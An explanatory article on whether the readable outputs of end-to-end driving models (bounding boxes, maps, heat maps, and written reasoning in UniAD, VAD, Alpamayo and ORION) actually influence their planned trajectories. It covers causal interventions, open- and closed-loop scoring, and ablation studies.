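# Whether explanations from end-to-end driving models are faithful to their decisions

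## Driving models, their explanations, and what it means for one to be faithful

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns sensor input, mostly camera images, into a planned trajectory, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Engineers train the whole network at once, usually on recordings of human driving. Many of these models also produce output that people can read, such as boxes around pedestrians, a map of the lanes, a coloured overlay on the camera image, or a sentence like "The car is slowing for a cyclist." Passengers, engineers and accident investigators will tend to take this output as the reason for the manoeuvre. They may be wrong, because the output does not show how the network arrived at the trajectory.

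### From separate modules to one network

Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a set of separate programs, each with a narrow job. Most self-driving cars of the time were built this way, according to *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021). In this classical pipeline, perception finds the objects and lanes, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning picks a path, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and brake. Each module passes the next a result whose meaning the designers fixed in advance, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead, walking left". After a crash, an engineer can check these results to find the module that erred. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this the pipeline's main advantage.

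The planner in such a car, the part that outputs the trajectory, receives information about the street only from perception, so it cannot use anything perception leaves out. Engineers call this a hard bottleneck, and it almost guarantees that the perception results contain what the planner acted on. The bottleneck is also the pipeline's weakness. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) points out that errors accumulate from module to module. The handovers also discard information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that a network that learns what to look for can draw indirect inferences that become impossible once the scene is reduced to a list of object locations. For example, a ball rolling out between parked cars is a good reason to brake, but a pipeline with no category for balls will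 not pass that information to the planner.

A single network avoids the problem because it can use anything in the picture. In 1988, Dean Pomerleau built the first neural driving model that worked from images, and PilotNet, a well-known successor from 2016, mapped video directly to vehicle controls. However, nobody decides what such a network's internal numbers should mean, so an engineer has no handovers between components to inspect.

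Since then many researchers have settled on a compromise, which Atakishiyev and colleagues call "modular end-to-end planning". It keeps the stages but makes them parts of one network, which engineers train jointly with the plan as the goal. The best-known examples are UniAD, from *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), and *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which represents lanes and road users in vector form instead of dense grids. Readability is part of the appeal. *GraphAD* (2024) says recent models have brought back perception and prediction tasks to provide transparency and interpretability for safety. But the modules of such a network can pass each other learned vectors that no person can read. The planner often receives these vectors, and it then loses the old guarantee, which depended on the planner having only readable inputs.

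### What the models offer as explanations

Three kinds of output matter here. An *intermediate output* is a readable result that the network computes before or beside the plan, such as object boxes, map lines, forecasts of other road users' paths, or an occupancy map of the ground they will take up. A *heat map* colours the camera image according to how much each region supposedly influenced the plan. Some methods compute the colours by tracing the output back through the network, and others by covering a region and recording how the output changes. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) applies heat maps to UniAD and two similar planners.

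A *written reason* is text that accounts for the manoeuvre. In newer systems, the driving model generates this text itself. These systems are driving vision-language-action models (driving VLAs), which build on a language model, take in images and output a trajectory, usually with written reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) names LINGO-2 and Alpamayo as examples and writes one planning step as (c, τ) = f(o, ℓ). Here o is the past observations, ℓ is a fixed prompt, c is text describing the intended manoeuvre, and τ is the trajectory. The notation does not specify whether τ depends on c.

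People want these outputs for different purposes. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, list developers who need to find faults, users who should trust the car no more than its abilities justify, and insurers and regulators who have to settle liability. A display that only looks sensible may satisfy a passenger, but it could lead a developer to spend months working on a pedestrian detector that had no part in the failure.

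### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for this difference come from research on natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that other researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Either can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that accompanies a model and is trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what people would write, but its training doesn't tie its words to the model's computation.

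Driving research has produced nearly the same arrangement. For the BDD-X dataset, annotators watched dash-cam clips and wrote down what the car did and why, such as "because the yellow bus has stopped". In a 2018 study described by Zablocki and colleagues, Kim and co-workers first trained a network to drive, then trained a second one to write such sentences, constraining it to attend to roughly the same parts of the image as the first. The annotators had not driven the cars, so they were guessing at a human driver's reasons, yet the system presents sentences like theirs as the reasons for its own decisions.

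Zablocki and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity" and contrast it with persuasiveness, since a persuasive explanation satisfies users whatever the model did. They warn that the usual ways of grading written explanations, human ratings and similarity to human-written text, reward persuasiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation may not be faithful. In their example, a heat map over a text highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight words and would make better decisions, although every map misrepresented what the model had used.

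In *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) measured the fidelity and "persuasibility" of driving heat maps separately. To assess fidelity, they masked the regions ranked highest in a heat map and compared the model's outputs before and after. To assess persuasibility, they asked five licensed drivers to rate the maps from 1 to 5 and to choose the right driving actions from partly revealed images.

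The two traditions seem to disagree about transparent systems. Zablocki and colleagues write that explanations from these systems are faithful by design, while Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to test. Jacovi and Goldberg's position is safer for end-to-end driving models, and Zablocki and colleagues reach it themselves when they discuss networks with extra readable outputs. They write that being able to infer other vehicles' future positions from a network's features "does not mean that these forecasts were actually used".

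A convincing explanation can be unfaithful even if nobody set out to deceive, mostly because the explanation and the plan respond to the same street. When a competent model stops at a red light, a competent describer of street scenes will mention the red light, even if the description has no connection to the model's decision. The explanation and the plan therefore agree often in ordinary traffic. They are most likely to disagree when the car does something odd, which is also when people most want to know why.

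### A pedestrian, a box and two models

An example with invented numbers makes the difference exact. A car is doing 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and a pedestrian stands in its lane 30 metres ahead. Either of two driving models could control the car. Both draw a box around the pedestrian and plan to brake gently, which would bring the car 9, 16 and 21 metres forward after one, two and three seconds. On an empty road, both would plan to keep a constant speed and reach 10, 20 and 30 metres.

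Inside, they differ. In the *chain model* the influence runs

camera → pedestrian box → plan

and the box is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect. In the *fork model* the camera image leads to the box and, separately, to the plan, and the speed reading feeds the plan too:

camera → pedestrian box

camera → plan ← speed

Here the image is a *common cause* of the box and the plan. They appear together because it produces both, and neither affects the other.

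If every scene starts at 10 metres per second and nobody interferes, no amount of recorded driving will distinguish the models. An experimenter can distinguish them in one step by intervening on their internals.

| What the experimenter does | Chain model: distance planned for 3 s | Fork model: distance planned for 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (pedestrian in the lane) | 21 m | 21 m |
| Removes the pedestrian from the camera image | 30 m | 30 m |
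| Deletes the box, leaves the image alone | 30 m | 21 m |
| Raises the speed reading to 12 m/s | 21 m | 27 m |

Only the chain model speeds up when the pedestrian box is removed. In the fork model, the box was correct but did not affect the decision. Removing the pedestrian from the image does not distinguish the two models. Zablocki and colleagues show a real example, in which Li and co-workers erased a pedestrian from a driving video and the model's output changed from Stop to Go. That is good evidence that the pedestrian caused the stop, but it does not show whether a pedestrian box inside the model did.

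The procedure in the table is an *intervention*: change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the plan moves. As a formula,

Δ = D( P(m, r), P(m′, r) )

where P is the planner, m the item under test, m′ its altered version, r everything else the planner receives, and D a distance between two plans. If D is the average gap over the three planned positions, deleting the box gives (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 ≈ 4.7 metres for the chain model and zero for the fork model.

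*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) raises a related concern in causal notation. A context variable C influences both the scene S and the plan Y, and S also influences Y. A planner trained by imitation learns P(Y | S), the distribution of plans given the scene in the recordings. The quantity of interest is P(Y | do(S)), the distribution of plans when someone intervenes to set the scene.

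A real network can combine a chain and a fork, since its planner can receive the same information by both routes. *CausalDrive* (2026) draws conventional driving models as something close to a chain, in which the scene feeds representations of road users and of the map, and these jointly determine the trajectory. That diagram describes the design, but how much influence takes each route depends on what the network learned, and only a test on the trained network can measure it.

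Such tests have pitfalls. Zablocki and colleagues point out that an edited scene has to look like real data and be internally consistent. For example, if an experimenter turns a green light red, the waiting pedestrians should start crossing. Edits inside a network carry a similar risk, because deleting a box may leave a combination of values that never occurred in training, and that alone may change the plan abruptly. A sound experiment therefore includes a comparison edit. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) fed statements about the scene to a driving planner and used two comparisons: statements taken from a different scene, and a control that altered the path in the same frames without using any statement.

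### Information that is present and information that counts

The fork model's box proves that the network has registered the pedestrian, but not that its plan responds to the pedestrian. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls these two properties *availability* and *authority*. A fact, such as an obstacle in the lane, is available if one can recover it from the model's internal state. It has authority if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the plan. The paper's measure of authority has the same form as the formula above, but replaces D with the divergence between two distributions of trajectories, because the model studied generates several candidate plans for each scene.

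That model was Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA. Cercola and colleagues built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle. A linear classifier, given the model's internal visual state, distinguished scenes with and without the obstacle almost perfectly (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet in every scene they evaluated with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model planned to enter the space the obstacle occupied. The obstacle had some authority over the plan, since at 8 metres most plans braked nearly to a stop, but they braked too late. Cercola and colleagues call authority insufficient when the plan changes little compared with its response to some other input and the car still makes contact. They check separately that the model can produce a safe plan at all, since a model unable to brake would fail however well it used its visual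 input.

The bounding boxes and forecasts that a network can display show that this information is available inside it. A claim that they faithfully explain its decisions also requires evidence that the information influences those decisions.

### Wrong, unused or incomplete

An explanation can be wrong about the street and still be faithful to the model's decision. Suppose a model draws a pedestrian box around a poster on a bus shelter and brakes because of that box. There is no pedestrian, but the box shows why the model braked, so an investigator would want to see it. An explanation can also describe the street accurately but have no effect on the plan, like the box in the fork model.

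To distinguish such cases, Jain and colleagues check whether each stated fact is correct, whether it is used, and whether it improves the driving score. The language-based model that wrote their facts missed about a third of the red lights in real images. A fixed rule then removed or shortened any candidate path that contradicted the facts, so every change to the drive had a stated cause, even when the stated fact was wrong. They detected no benefit when they gave the same facts to two learned components instead. Use and effect on the driving score must be checked separately because a shorter path can be safer for reasons unrelated to the fact that caused the change.

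It is harder to catch an explanation that is true and shaped the plan but leaves out something that mattered as much. Deleting what the explanation mentions will not reveal the omission. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two tests from language research that together do better. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output changes when the explanation's top-ranked features are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how closely those features alone reproduce the output. If a third model's plan depended on both the box and the speed reading, an explanation that showed only the box would do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency.

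Every readable explanation leaves something out, because a full account of a network would be the network itself. Zablocki and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between completeness and intelligibility. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is unattainable and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. In driving, they might find that a pedestrian box governs the plan at walking pace but hardly affects it at 50 km/h.

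### How researchers score a plan

Most published scores for these models come from *open-loop* tests. The model outputs a plan from recorded sensor data, and researchers compare the plan with what the human driver did next. The plan never controls the car. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator, and each new image depends on its earlier actions.

The usual open-loop benchmark is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. Each recording car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser range scanner), and the labels include three-dimensional boxes for 23 classes of object. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports about 40,000 key frames, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

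*L2 error* is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's position at the same moment. Papers report it for one, two and three seconds ahead, but they calculate it in two incompatible ways. *ActiveAD* (2024) explains that UniAD's three-second figure is the error at exactly three seconds, while VAD's is the average of all errors up to then. If the human driver had braked in the invented example and the model had planned to carry on, UniAD's method would give 9 metres and VAD's, with one position per second, would give 4.7. *ExploreVLA* (2026) reports an average error of 0.77 metres for its model under UniAD's method and 0.44 under VAD's.

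*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between corresponding positions on two trajectories. It can compare a plan with a human drive or, as D in an intervention, the plan before a change with the plan after it. *Collision rate* is the share of cases in which the planned path would hit something. To compute it, the researcher places a car-sized box at each planned position and checks for overlap with other road users in the recording. UniAD's version counts only vehicles, so *ActiveAD* warns that the true rate may be higher than reported.

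A low L2 error means that the plan resembled a human's. The chain model and the fork model would get the same score on every recording that starts at 10 metres per second. A model can even score well on such recordings by relying largely on its ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate.

Closed-loop tests are more demanding because the model's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test, gives full marks for avoiding a crash and partial marks for crashing at a lower speed (*PrismAD*, 2026). Cercola and colleagues ran their obstacle experiment in both open and closed loop. In open loop, 58.1% of Alpamayo-1.5's sampled plans entered the obstacle's space. The model might still have corrected itself as it drew closer, so they also let it drive and replan in reconstructions of real scenes. Front collisions rose from about one run in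 four without the added obstacle to about four in five with it.

Open-loop tests of an explanation isolate the effect of an edit better than closed-loop tests. In open loop, the two plans start from the same images and speed, so any difference beyond the model's own randomness comes from the edit. In closed loop, the two runs diverge after the first changed plan, and the model then receives images of different scenes. But only closed loop can show whether a half-metre shift in the plan disappears at the next replanning step or ends in a collision.

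## What the planner can read in UniAD, VAD and language-based models

Developers of modular end-to-end models often present readability as a reason to use them. In *Insights into Top Paper Nominee* (2023), an interview on the CVPR website, the UniAD team compared their model with earlier end-to-end research and said that "it offers more representative intermediates of different tasks and is more interpretable". *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving*, their paper on the model, describes networks that go straight from images to a trajectory as "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability". In the VAD paper, Jiang and colleagues criticize such networks on similar grounds and say that VAD's vector forecasts have "great interpretability". Neither paper measures interpretability. The claim matters beyond these two models because a 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*,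 still treats both as representative designs.

The published architecture is the easiest evidence to check. If no computation leads from a readable output to the plan, that output cannot have affected the plan, whatever the network learned. An architecture diagram can therefore refute a claim of faithfulness but not confirm one, because training may leave a connection almost unused.

### UniAD from cameras to plan

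UniAD's encoder converts images from six cameras into *bird's-eye-view features*, a grid of vectors that describes the surroundings from above. According to the supplement to *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving*, the grid has 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre wide, and reaches 51.2 metres ahead of the car, behind it and to either side. The grid holds more than ten million numbers, 256 per cell, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

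Later modules extract information from the grid with *queries*. A query is a learned vector, also 256 numbers long in UniAD, that represents one object, one piece of the map or the car itself. It gathers information through *attention*, which compares the query with other vectors, weights each one, and adds the weighted sum of their contents to the query. A small decoder can then turn the query into something readable, such as a box.

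The tracking module starts with 900 object queries. Some detect new objects in the grid, and others follow objects from earlier frames. The decoder computes a box and a confidence score from each query. While the car drives, UniAD filters out new objects that score below 0.4 and permanently removes a tracked object once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. One extra query represents the car itself and passes through the same module.

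The mapping module uses 300 queries for lanes, boundaries and pedestrian crossings, and one more for the drivable area. The motion forecasting module then lets the queries of road users exchange information with one another and with the 300 map queries. It also samples the grid around the point that each road user seems to be heading for. It outputs six possible six-second paths per road user. The car's own query goes through the same steps, and the module decodes a rough plan from it. An occupancy module then predicts which parts of the ground other road users will take up over the next two seconds.

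The planner comes last. It combines the tracking and forecasting modules' output versions of the car's own query with a learned vector for the navigation command (turn left, turn right or keep forward). The result passes through three layers of attention over the bird's-eye-view grid, and a small network converts it into six positions covering three seconds. While driving, UniAD also shifts this trajectory away from areas the occupancy module predicts will be occupied, which makes occupancy the only readable output that acts directly on the plan.

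### Routes around UniAD's boxes and lines

The planner's listed inputs are the car's own query, the command and the grid, with occupancy used only for the final correction, although the supplement describes the planner as taking "all upstream results into consideration". The list doesn't include boxes, map lines, forecasts or other road users' queries. A pedestrian's query can therefore influence the first version of the plan only through the car's own query, which may have picked up information from it during forecasting.

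This arrangement is deliberate. The UniAD paper argues that a query draws on a wider part of the scene than a box does, which reduces the effect of errors made in earlier modules. A box reduces a pedestrian to a position, a size and a few other values. The query may also contain information suggesting that the pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, or that the detection is doubtful. These are good engineering reasons for using queries, but the benefit comes from information that the box does not show.

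Later modules use some of the decoded numbers. The forecasting module takes as inputs each road user's position and the end point of its provisional forecast, and the occupancy module also takes positions. The centre of a displayed box can therefore affect the plan indirectly. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a way for the box's length, width or class label to do the same.

There is even less reason to treat the drivable area as an explanation. UniAD passes on only the 300 queries for individual map elements. The query for the drivable area stays in the mapping module, as do the later layers that draw the shapes of lanes and crossings. In the published design, the shaded road surface and the plan are separate products of the same grid, like the two outputs of the fork model, so a passenger who sees the car stay within the shading can't conclude that the shading guided it.

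The planner can bypass the readable outputs most directly by attending to the bird's-eye-view grid itself. Anything in the images that survives the encoder can reach the plan this way, even if no other module detects it. In principle, the whole plan could be based on this information. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a simple model called BEV-Planner in which one query for the car attends to bird's-eye-view features and a small network outputs the trajectory. It has no detection, mapping or forecasting modules, yet it achieved competitive open-loop scores. UniAD's last stage has much the same form, with additional information in the query. BEV-Planner shows that a planner can work without detected boxes, but not how much UniAD relies on its grid.

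UniAD's training somewhat limits what the grid contains. The first stage trained the tracking and mapping modules, and the second trained everything from tracking to planning together, but with the image network and the bird's-eye-view encoder frozen. The planning objective therefore never changed the grid. Its contents come from training on detection and mapping, so it is less likely than a fully retrained model's grid to hold planning cues unrelated to objects and roads. But a grid that can support detection also contains traces of objects that the detector narrowly misses, and the planner can use those.

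### VAD's planner and its constraints

VAD's encoder builds a grid of bird's-eye-view features, as UniAD's does, but VAD's planner has no direct access to it. A set of map queries and 300 agent queries draw on these features. The larger version of VAD represents the map as up to 100 lines of 20 points each, covering lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Decoders turn the agent queries into objects with several possible future paths, each with a probability.

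A separate query for the car then collects information in two steps. It first attends to the agent queries and then to the map queries. Jiang and colleagues write the final step as

plan = PlanHead([Q′, Q″, s], c)

where Q′ is the car's query after the first step, Q″ is the same query after the second, s is the car's ego status, which is optional here, and c is the navigation command. *CogAD Cognitive Hierarchy Guided End to End Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises VAD for exactly this design, because the planner gets no general view of the scene beyond individual objects and map elements. For someone who wants an explanation, the omission is an advantage. Visual information can reach VAD's planner only through vectors that also produce objects and lines.

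The planner still receives the vectors and not the drawings. The one decoded quantity that Jiang and colleagues feed into it is position. They convert the predicted position of each object or map element into a vector and use it when the car's query compares itself with the others. In the usual form of this operation, with q as the car's query and kᵢ, pᵢ and vᵢ as the content used for comparison, the position vector and the content passed on for object i, the result is

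Σ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ grows with (q + p₀) · (kᵢ + pᵢ)

and p₀ is the position vector of the car. Position thus affects how much weight an object gets. What the planner then takes from the object, vᵢ, comes from its query. Moving a pedestrian's predicted position could change the plan, but the label "pedestrian" and the forecast path on the screen have no such route.

The version of VAD that Jiang and colleagues drove in a simulator has another route to the planner. An added branch crops the upper middle of the front camera image, processes it with an image network and classifies the traffic light as "red" or "green". The planning head receives the same image features directly, but the description doesn't mention it receiving the classification. The displayed color could therefore disagree with the plan, for example if the model displays "green" but stops for a red light.

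VAD's abstract calls its forecasts and map lines "explicit instance-level planning constraints". These constraints are three penalties in the training loss, the number that training minimises, and the car does not check them on the road. The first penalises plans that come too close to another road user's most probable forecast path, with margins of 1.5 metres to the side and 3 metres lengthwise. For example, a plan that passes 1 metre to the side of a forecast car adds 0.5 to this penalty for that moment. The second penalises plans that come within a metre of a predicted road boundary, and the third penalises plans that point in a different direction from the nearest lane divider. Only objects and lines with a confidence of at least 0.5 count towards the penalties.

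These penalties train VAD to produce plans that fit its own forecasts and maps. A person watching the display will usually see the plan agree with them, and will probably trust the display more as a result. But engineers could get the same agreement from a fork model by penalising it for every mismatch between its two outputs. The penalties apply only during training, so if VAD forecasts on the road that a cyclist will cross the planned path, no component checks the plan against the forecast and corrects the plan. UniAD also has a training penalty for collisions, but its occupancy correction still runs while the car drives.

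The differences between the two planners are easiest to see side by side.

| Information | Route to the plan in UniAD | Route to the plan in VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view grid | Direct | Through agent and map queries |
| Queries for other road users | Through the car's own query | Direct |
| Map queries | Through the car's own query | Direct |
| Decoded positions | Through forecasting and occupancy | Through attention weights |
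| Drawn forecasts | End points feed back into forecasting | None while driving |
| Predicted occupancy | Correction of the finished plan | No such output |

### Where the speed reading enters

The car's own motion, or ego status, can determine much of a plan, but no box or map line shows it. Li and colleagues traced where ego status enters each model. The official version of UniAD uses it in the module that builds the bird's-eye-view features but does not give it to the planner separately. Jiang and colleagues left ego status out of VAD's main results so that the model would not learn a shortcut, and reported a second set of results with it. But Li and colleagues found that the official version of VAD without ego status in the planner still uses it in the bird's-eye-view module.

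*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes the remaining way ego status enters VAD. The model's encoder starts with a set of queries for the grid cells and adds features computed from the car's motion before the queries collect anything from the images. The paper identifies this early mixing as a main source of the model's over-reliance on ego status. Giving such an encoder motion data is sensible, because the grid combines camera frames from different moments and the software has to know how far the car has moved to line them up.

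Mixing the speed into the grid makes a plan harder to explain. If VAD slows down and displays a pedestrian, the plan may be responding partly to the speed even if it depends strongly on the pedestrian's query, because that query came from a grid that also contains speed information. Blanking the grid removes its camera and speed information together, while removing ego status only from the planner's final input leaves speed information in the grid. To separate the two causes, a researcher has to change the camera images and the speed reading independently, before the model combines them.

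### Correct boxes without effect, and effects without boxes

In the earlier formula for an intervention, P was the planner and r everything it received besides the item under test. In UniAD and VAD, the item that reaches later modules is mainly a query, q. The box is a separate computation from it:

b = h(q)

plan = P(q, r)

Here h is the decoder that produces the box. For UniAD, P has to include both the forecasting module and the planner, because the query reaches the plan through the forecasting module. Apart from the position inputs described above, b does not appear in the second line, so two kinds of failure are possible.

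The box can be correct even when the planner does not use the object. Training with labelled boxes forces q to contain the information h uses to draw the pedestrian, so that information is available in Cercola and colleagues' sense. But nothing in training requires the plan to change when this information changes. The attention weight on the pedestrian's query may be close to zero, or it may be large but later layers may cancel out the query's contribution. If the speed reading and navigation command are enough to imitate the human driver in most recordings, the training loss puts little pressure on the planner to use information about the pedestrian.

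A planner can be right to ignore an object. A parked car 40 metres behind should rarely affect the plan, and a good model will detect it and plan as if it weren't there. But the display draws that car the same way as the pedestrian in front. If a screen shows 30 correct boxes and only two affected the plan, viewers can't tell which two, and they will tend to assume it was the ones that would have affected their own driving.

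The opposite failure occurs when the box is wrong or missing but the plan responds correctly to the object. Suppose the decoder describes a box with ten numbers and a query has 256. For small changes, the decoder behaves like a matrix with ten rows and 256 columns, so at most ten independent directions of change in the query affect the box, and at least 246 leave it unchanged. The planner can depend on any of those 246 and can ignore the ten. This does not prove that a trained planner does either, but it explains why the query may contain much information that the box does not show.

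The UniAD paper includes a case that looks like this failure, but presents it as a strength. In two consecutive frames, one vehicle approaches an intersection at high speed from far away while another waits. The tracking module misses the fast vehicle in the first frame and detects it in the second, but misses the waiting one in both. The planner's attention maps show strong responses at both vehicles' positions, even in the first frame, when neither has a box. The paper also reports that plans stay reasonable when the tracker gets an object's heading badly wrong.

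The classical pipeline could not have recovered in this way. UniAD's behaviour is plainly better for a passenger but awkward for an investigator, because the car may yield to something that its own record does not contain. The attention weights show that the planner took information directly from the grid at the positions of the undetected vehicles. They do not prove that those vehicles caused the plan, and the developers did not remove the vehicles to see whether the plan changed.

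Information missing from the display reaches the planner differently in the two models. UniAD filters its object queries by confidence, so an object that never passes the cut-off can reach the planner only through the grid or the car's own query. VAD's planner cannot attend to the grid, but Jiang and colleagues describe a confidence cut-off only for the training penalties, not for the queries that the car's query attends to. A query with a confidence of 0.3 could therefore be too weak for a display to draw and still affect the plan. Lowering the display's cut-off would reveal such objects in VAD, along with many false ones. In UniAD, it would reveal only objects that the tracking module had represented as queries.

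### From written reasoning to trajectory

In a driving VLA, the readable item is a text, and the same question applies to it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the models they study with two steps:

c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

The model first generates a text c from its input x, which consists of camera frames, the car's recent motion and some fixed text. It then generates a trajectory a from both c and x. The symbol ~ means the model draws a sample from a probability distribution.

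The model generates the text first, and the trajectory can depend on it. But the second step also takes x as input. If training produces a model in which p(a | c, x) equals p(a | x), the text has no effect on the trajectory, even though it was an input. The order of the outputs is therefore weak evidence that the text affects the trajectory, though a person who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" half a second before the car slows will naturally assume that it does.

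The models differ in how they carry out the second step. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) distinguishes two common methods. In one, the language model generates the movement piece by piece, as it generates words. In the other, a separate module refines random noise or the language model's internal vectors into a trajectory. *Reasoning-VLA* instead uses a set of learned queries to produce the whole trajectory in a single step.

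AutoVLA belongs to the first group. A language model generates text one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it. AutoVLA adds tokens for physical actions to the vocabulary, so the reasoning and the trajectory form a single sequence. Each action token therefore depends on the images, the reasoning and any earlier action tokens. Changing a sentence of the reasoning changes the context for every action token.

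This connects the text to the trajectory about as directly as possible, but the action tokens can also draw on the image tokens at the start of the sequence, just as UniAD's planner can draw on the grid. The connection does not guarantee that the meaning of the text affects the trajectory. The action tokens could depend on the length of the reasoning, or on a stock phrase that happens to accompany turns in the training data.

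In Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in the camera images and writes one sentence that links the manoeuvre to a cause. A separate diffusion module then generates the trajectory by refining random noise over several steps, using the language model's internal state as input. That state represents both the images and the sentence, so the module can attend to "stop for the pedestrian", to the part of the image that shows the pedestrian, or to both.

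Manalu and colleagues chose these two models partly because they share an architecture. Alpamayo-R1, in the version they tested, learned only from examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards. If the text affects the trajectory in one model but not the other, the architecture cannot explain the difference.

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead passes everything the planner receives through a single vector. The model begins with several groups of queries that collect information from the cameras. A group of 600 perception queries feeds decoders for objects, lanes, traffic lights and the motion of other road users. Another 512 scene queries go to the language model, together with 16 history queries that store information from earlier frames. The perception and scene queries exchange information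 early on, so they may influence each other, but the model does not use the decoded boxes any further, and Fu and colleagues call the decoders auxiliary. There is therefore even less reason to treat ORION's boxes as an explanation of the plan than there is for UniAD's.

The language model answers a series of questions about the scene, ending with what the car should do. Its last answer contains a special planning token, s, which depends on everything before it:

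s ~ p(s | scene, history, question, answers)

The planner receives the vector for this one token. During training, one small network converts the vector into a probability distribution, another converts the human driver's trajectory into a second distribution, and a penalty on the difference between the two distributions makes them more similar. A decoder then turns a sample into a trajectory. Fu and colleagues intend the token to accumulate the model's understanding and reasoning, and argue that this lets the reasoning guide the trajectory.

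This resembles the hard bottleneck of the classical pipeline, since the planner depends on one narrow input, but here nobody can read that input. The planning token can draw on the written answers and also directly on the scene and history vectors, and the planner cannot separate these sources. If the answers recommend turning left but the token encodes a right turn taken from the scene vectors, the car turns right. Manalu and colleagues likewise write that ORION's planner depends on the embedding of a planning token "rather than on the emitted text".

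Fu and colleagues also describe Senna, in which a language model outputs a short command such as "turn left" to guide a version of VAD, which computes the trajectory. A person can read exactly what the language model passed to VAD. Fu and colleagues argue that this split prevents engineers from training reasoning and trajectory together, which is an old objection to separate modules. VAD also still gets its own view of the street, so the command can explain at most part of the plan.

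OmniDrive's written reasoning appears to have no effect on its trajectory. Manalu and colleagues considered the model for their experiments but rejected it because its planning head does not depend on the reasoning output, so editing the text could not change the plan. If that account is right, the reasoning cannot cause OmniDrive's manoeuvres, but it could still describe them correctly, since both outputs come from the same images.

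Fu and colleagues describe OmniDrive differently, as a model that predicts its trajectory as text. If so, the reasoning and the coordinates could share one sequence, as in AutoVLA, and the reasoning could affect the plan. Manalu and colleagues' account is the better guide on this question because they examined the model specifically to find out whether editing the text could affect the trajectory. The two descriptions may also refer to different versions. Anyone who relies on a model's explanations has to check what they are connected to in the version that runs in the car.

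## Retraining the model without some of its modules

The diagrams of UniAD and VAD show how information reaches the planner, but not whether each route improves the driving. To test this, developers retrain the model without one of its modules, keep the data and the rest of the design the same, and compare how well the two versions drive. Researchers call this an *ablation*. The UniAD team offered ablations as the main evidence for its perception and prediction modules, and developers of driving VLAs make the same comparison when they train a model without written reasoning.

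The result of an ablation is a difference between two driving scores:

S(P₁) − S(P₂)

Here P₁ is the planner trained with the module, P₂ is the planner trained without it, and S is a score such as the collision rate. P₁ and P₂ are separate networks, and every weight can differ between them, whereas the intervention in the pedestrian example used only one network. An ablation helps a designer decide whether a module is worth building, but it is much less useful for explaining why a particular car braked, because P₂ was not driving that car.

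### The case for the modules

The UniAD team trained 13 versions with different combinations of tasks. Four of them output a plan.

| UniAD version | Average L2 error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planning with tracking, mapping and forecasting | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| The same with occupancy added (full model) | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All tasks, but in separate branches | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

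*Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* concludes from these figures that safe planning requires both forecasting and occupancy prediction. The full model collides much less often than the planning-only version, but most of the improvement comes when occupancy prediction is added. Tracking, mapping and forecasting together lower the collision rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. No version with a planner leaves out only tracking or only mapping, so the table doesn't show either module's separate contribution to the plan. The evidence for those two modules comes from forecasting, where adding both reduced the error of the best forecast from 0.815 to 0.736 metres.

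The version with separate branches is the best evidence that the connections between modules matter. It learned the same five tasks as the full model but planned worse than the model trained only to plan. If training on the tasks together were all that mattered, it should have planned nearly as well as the full model.

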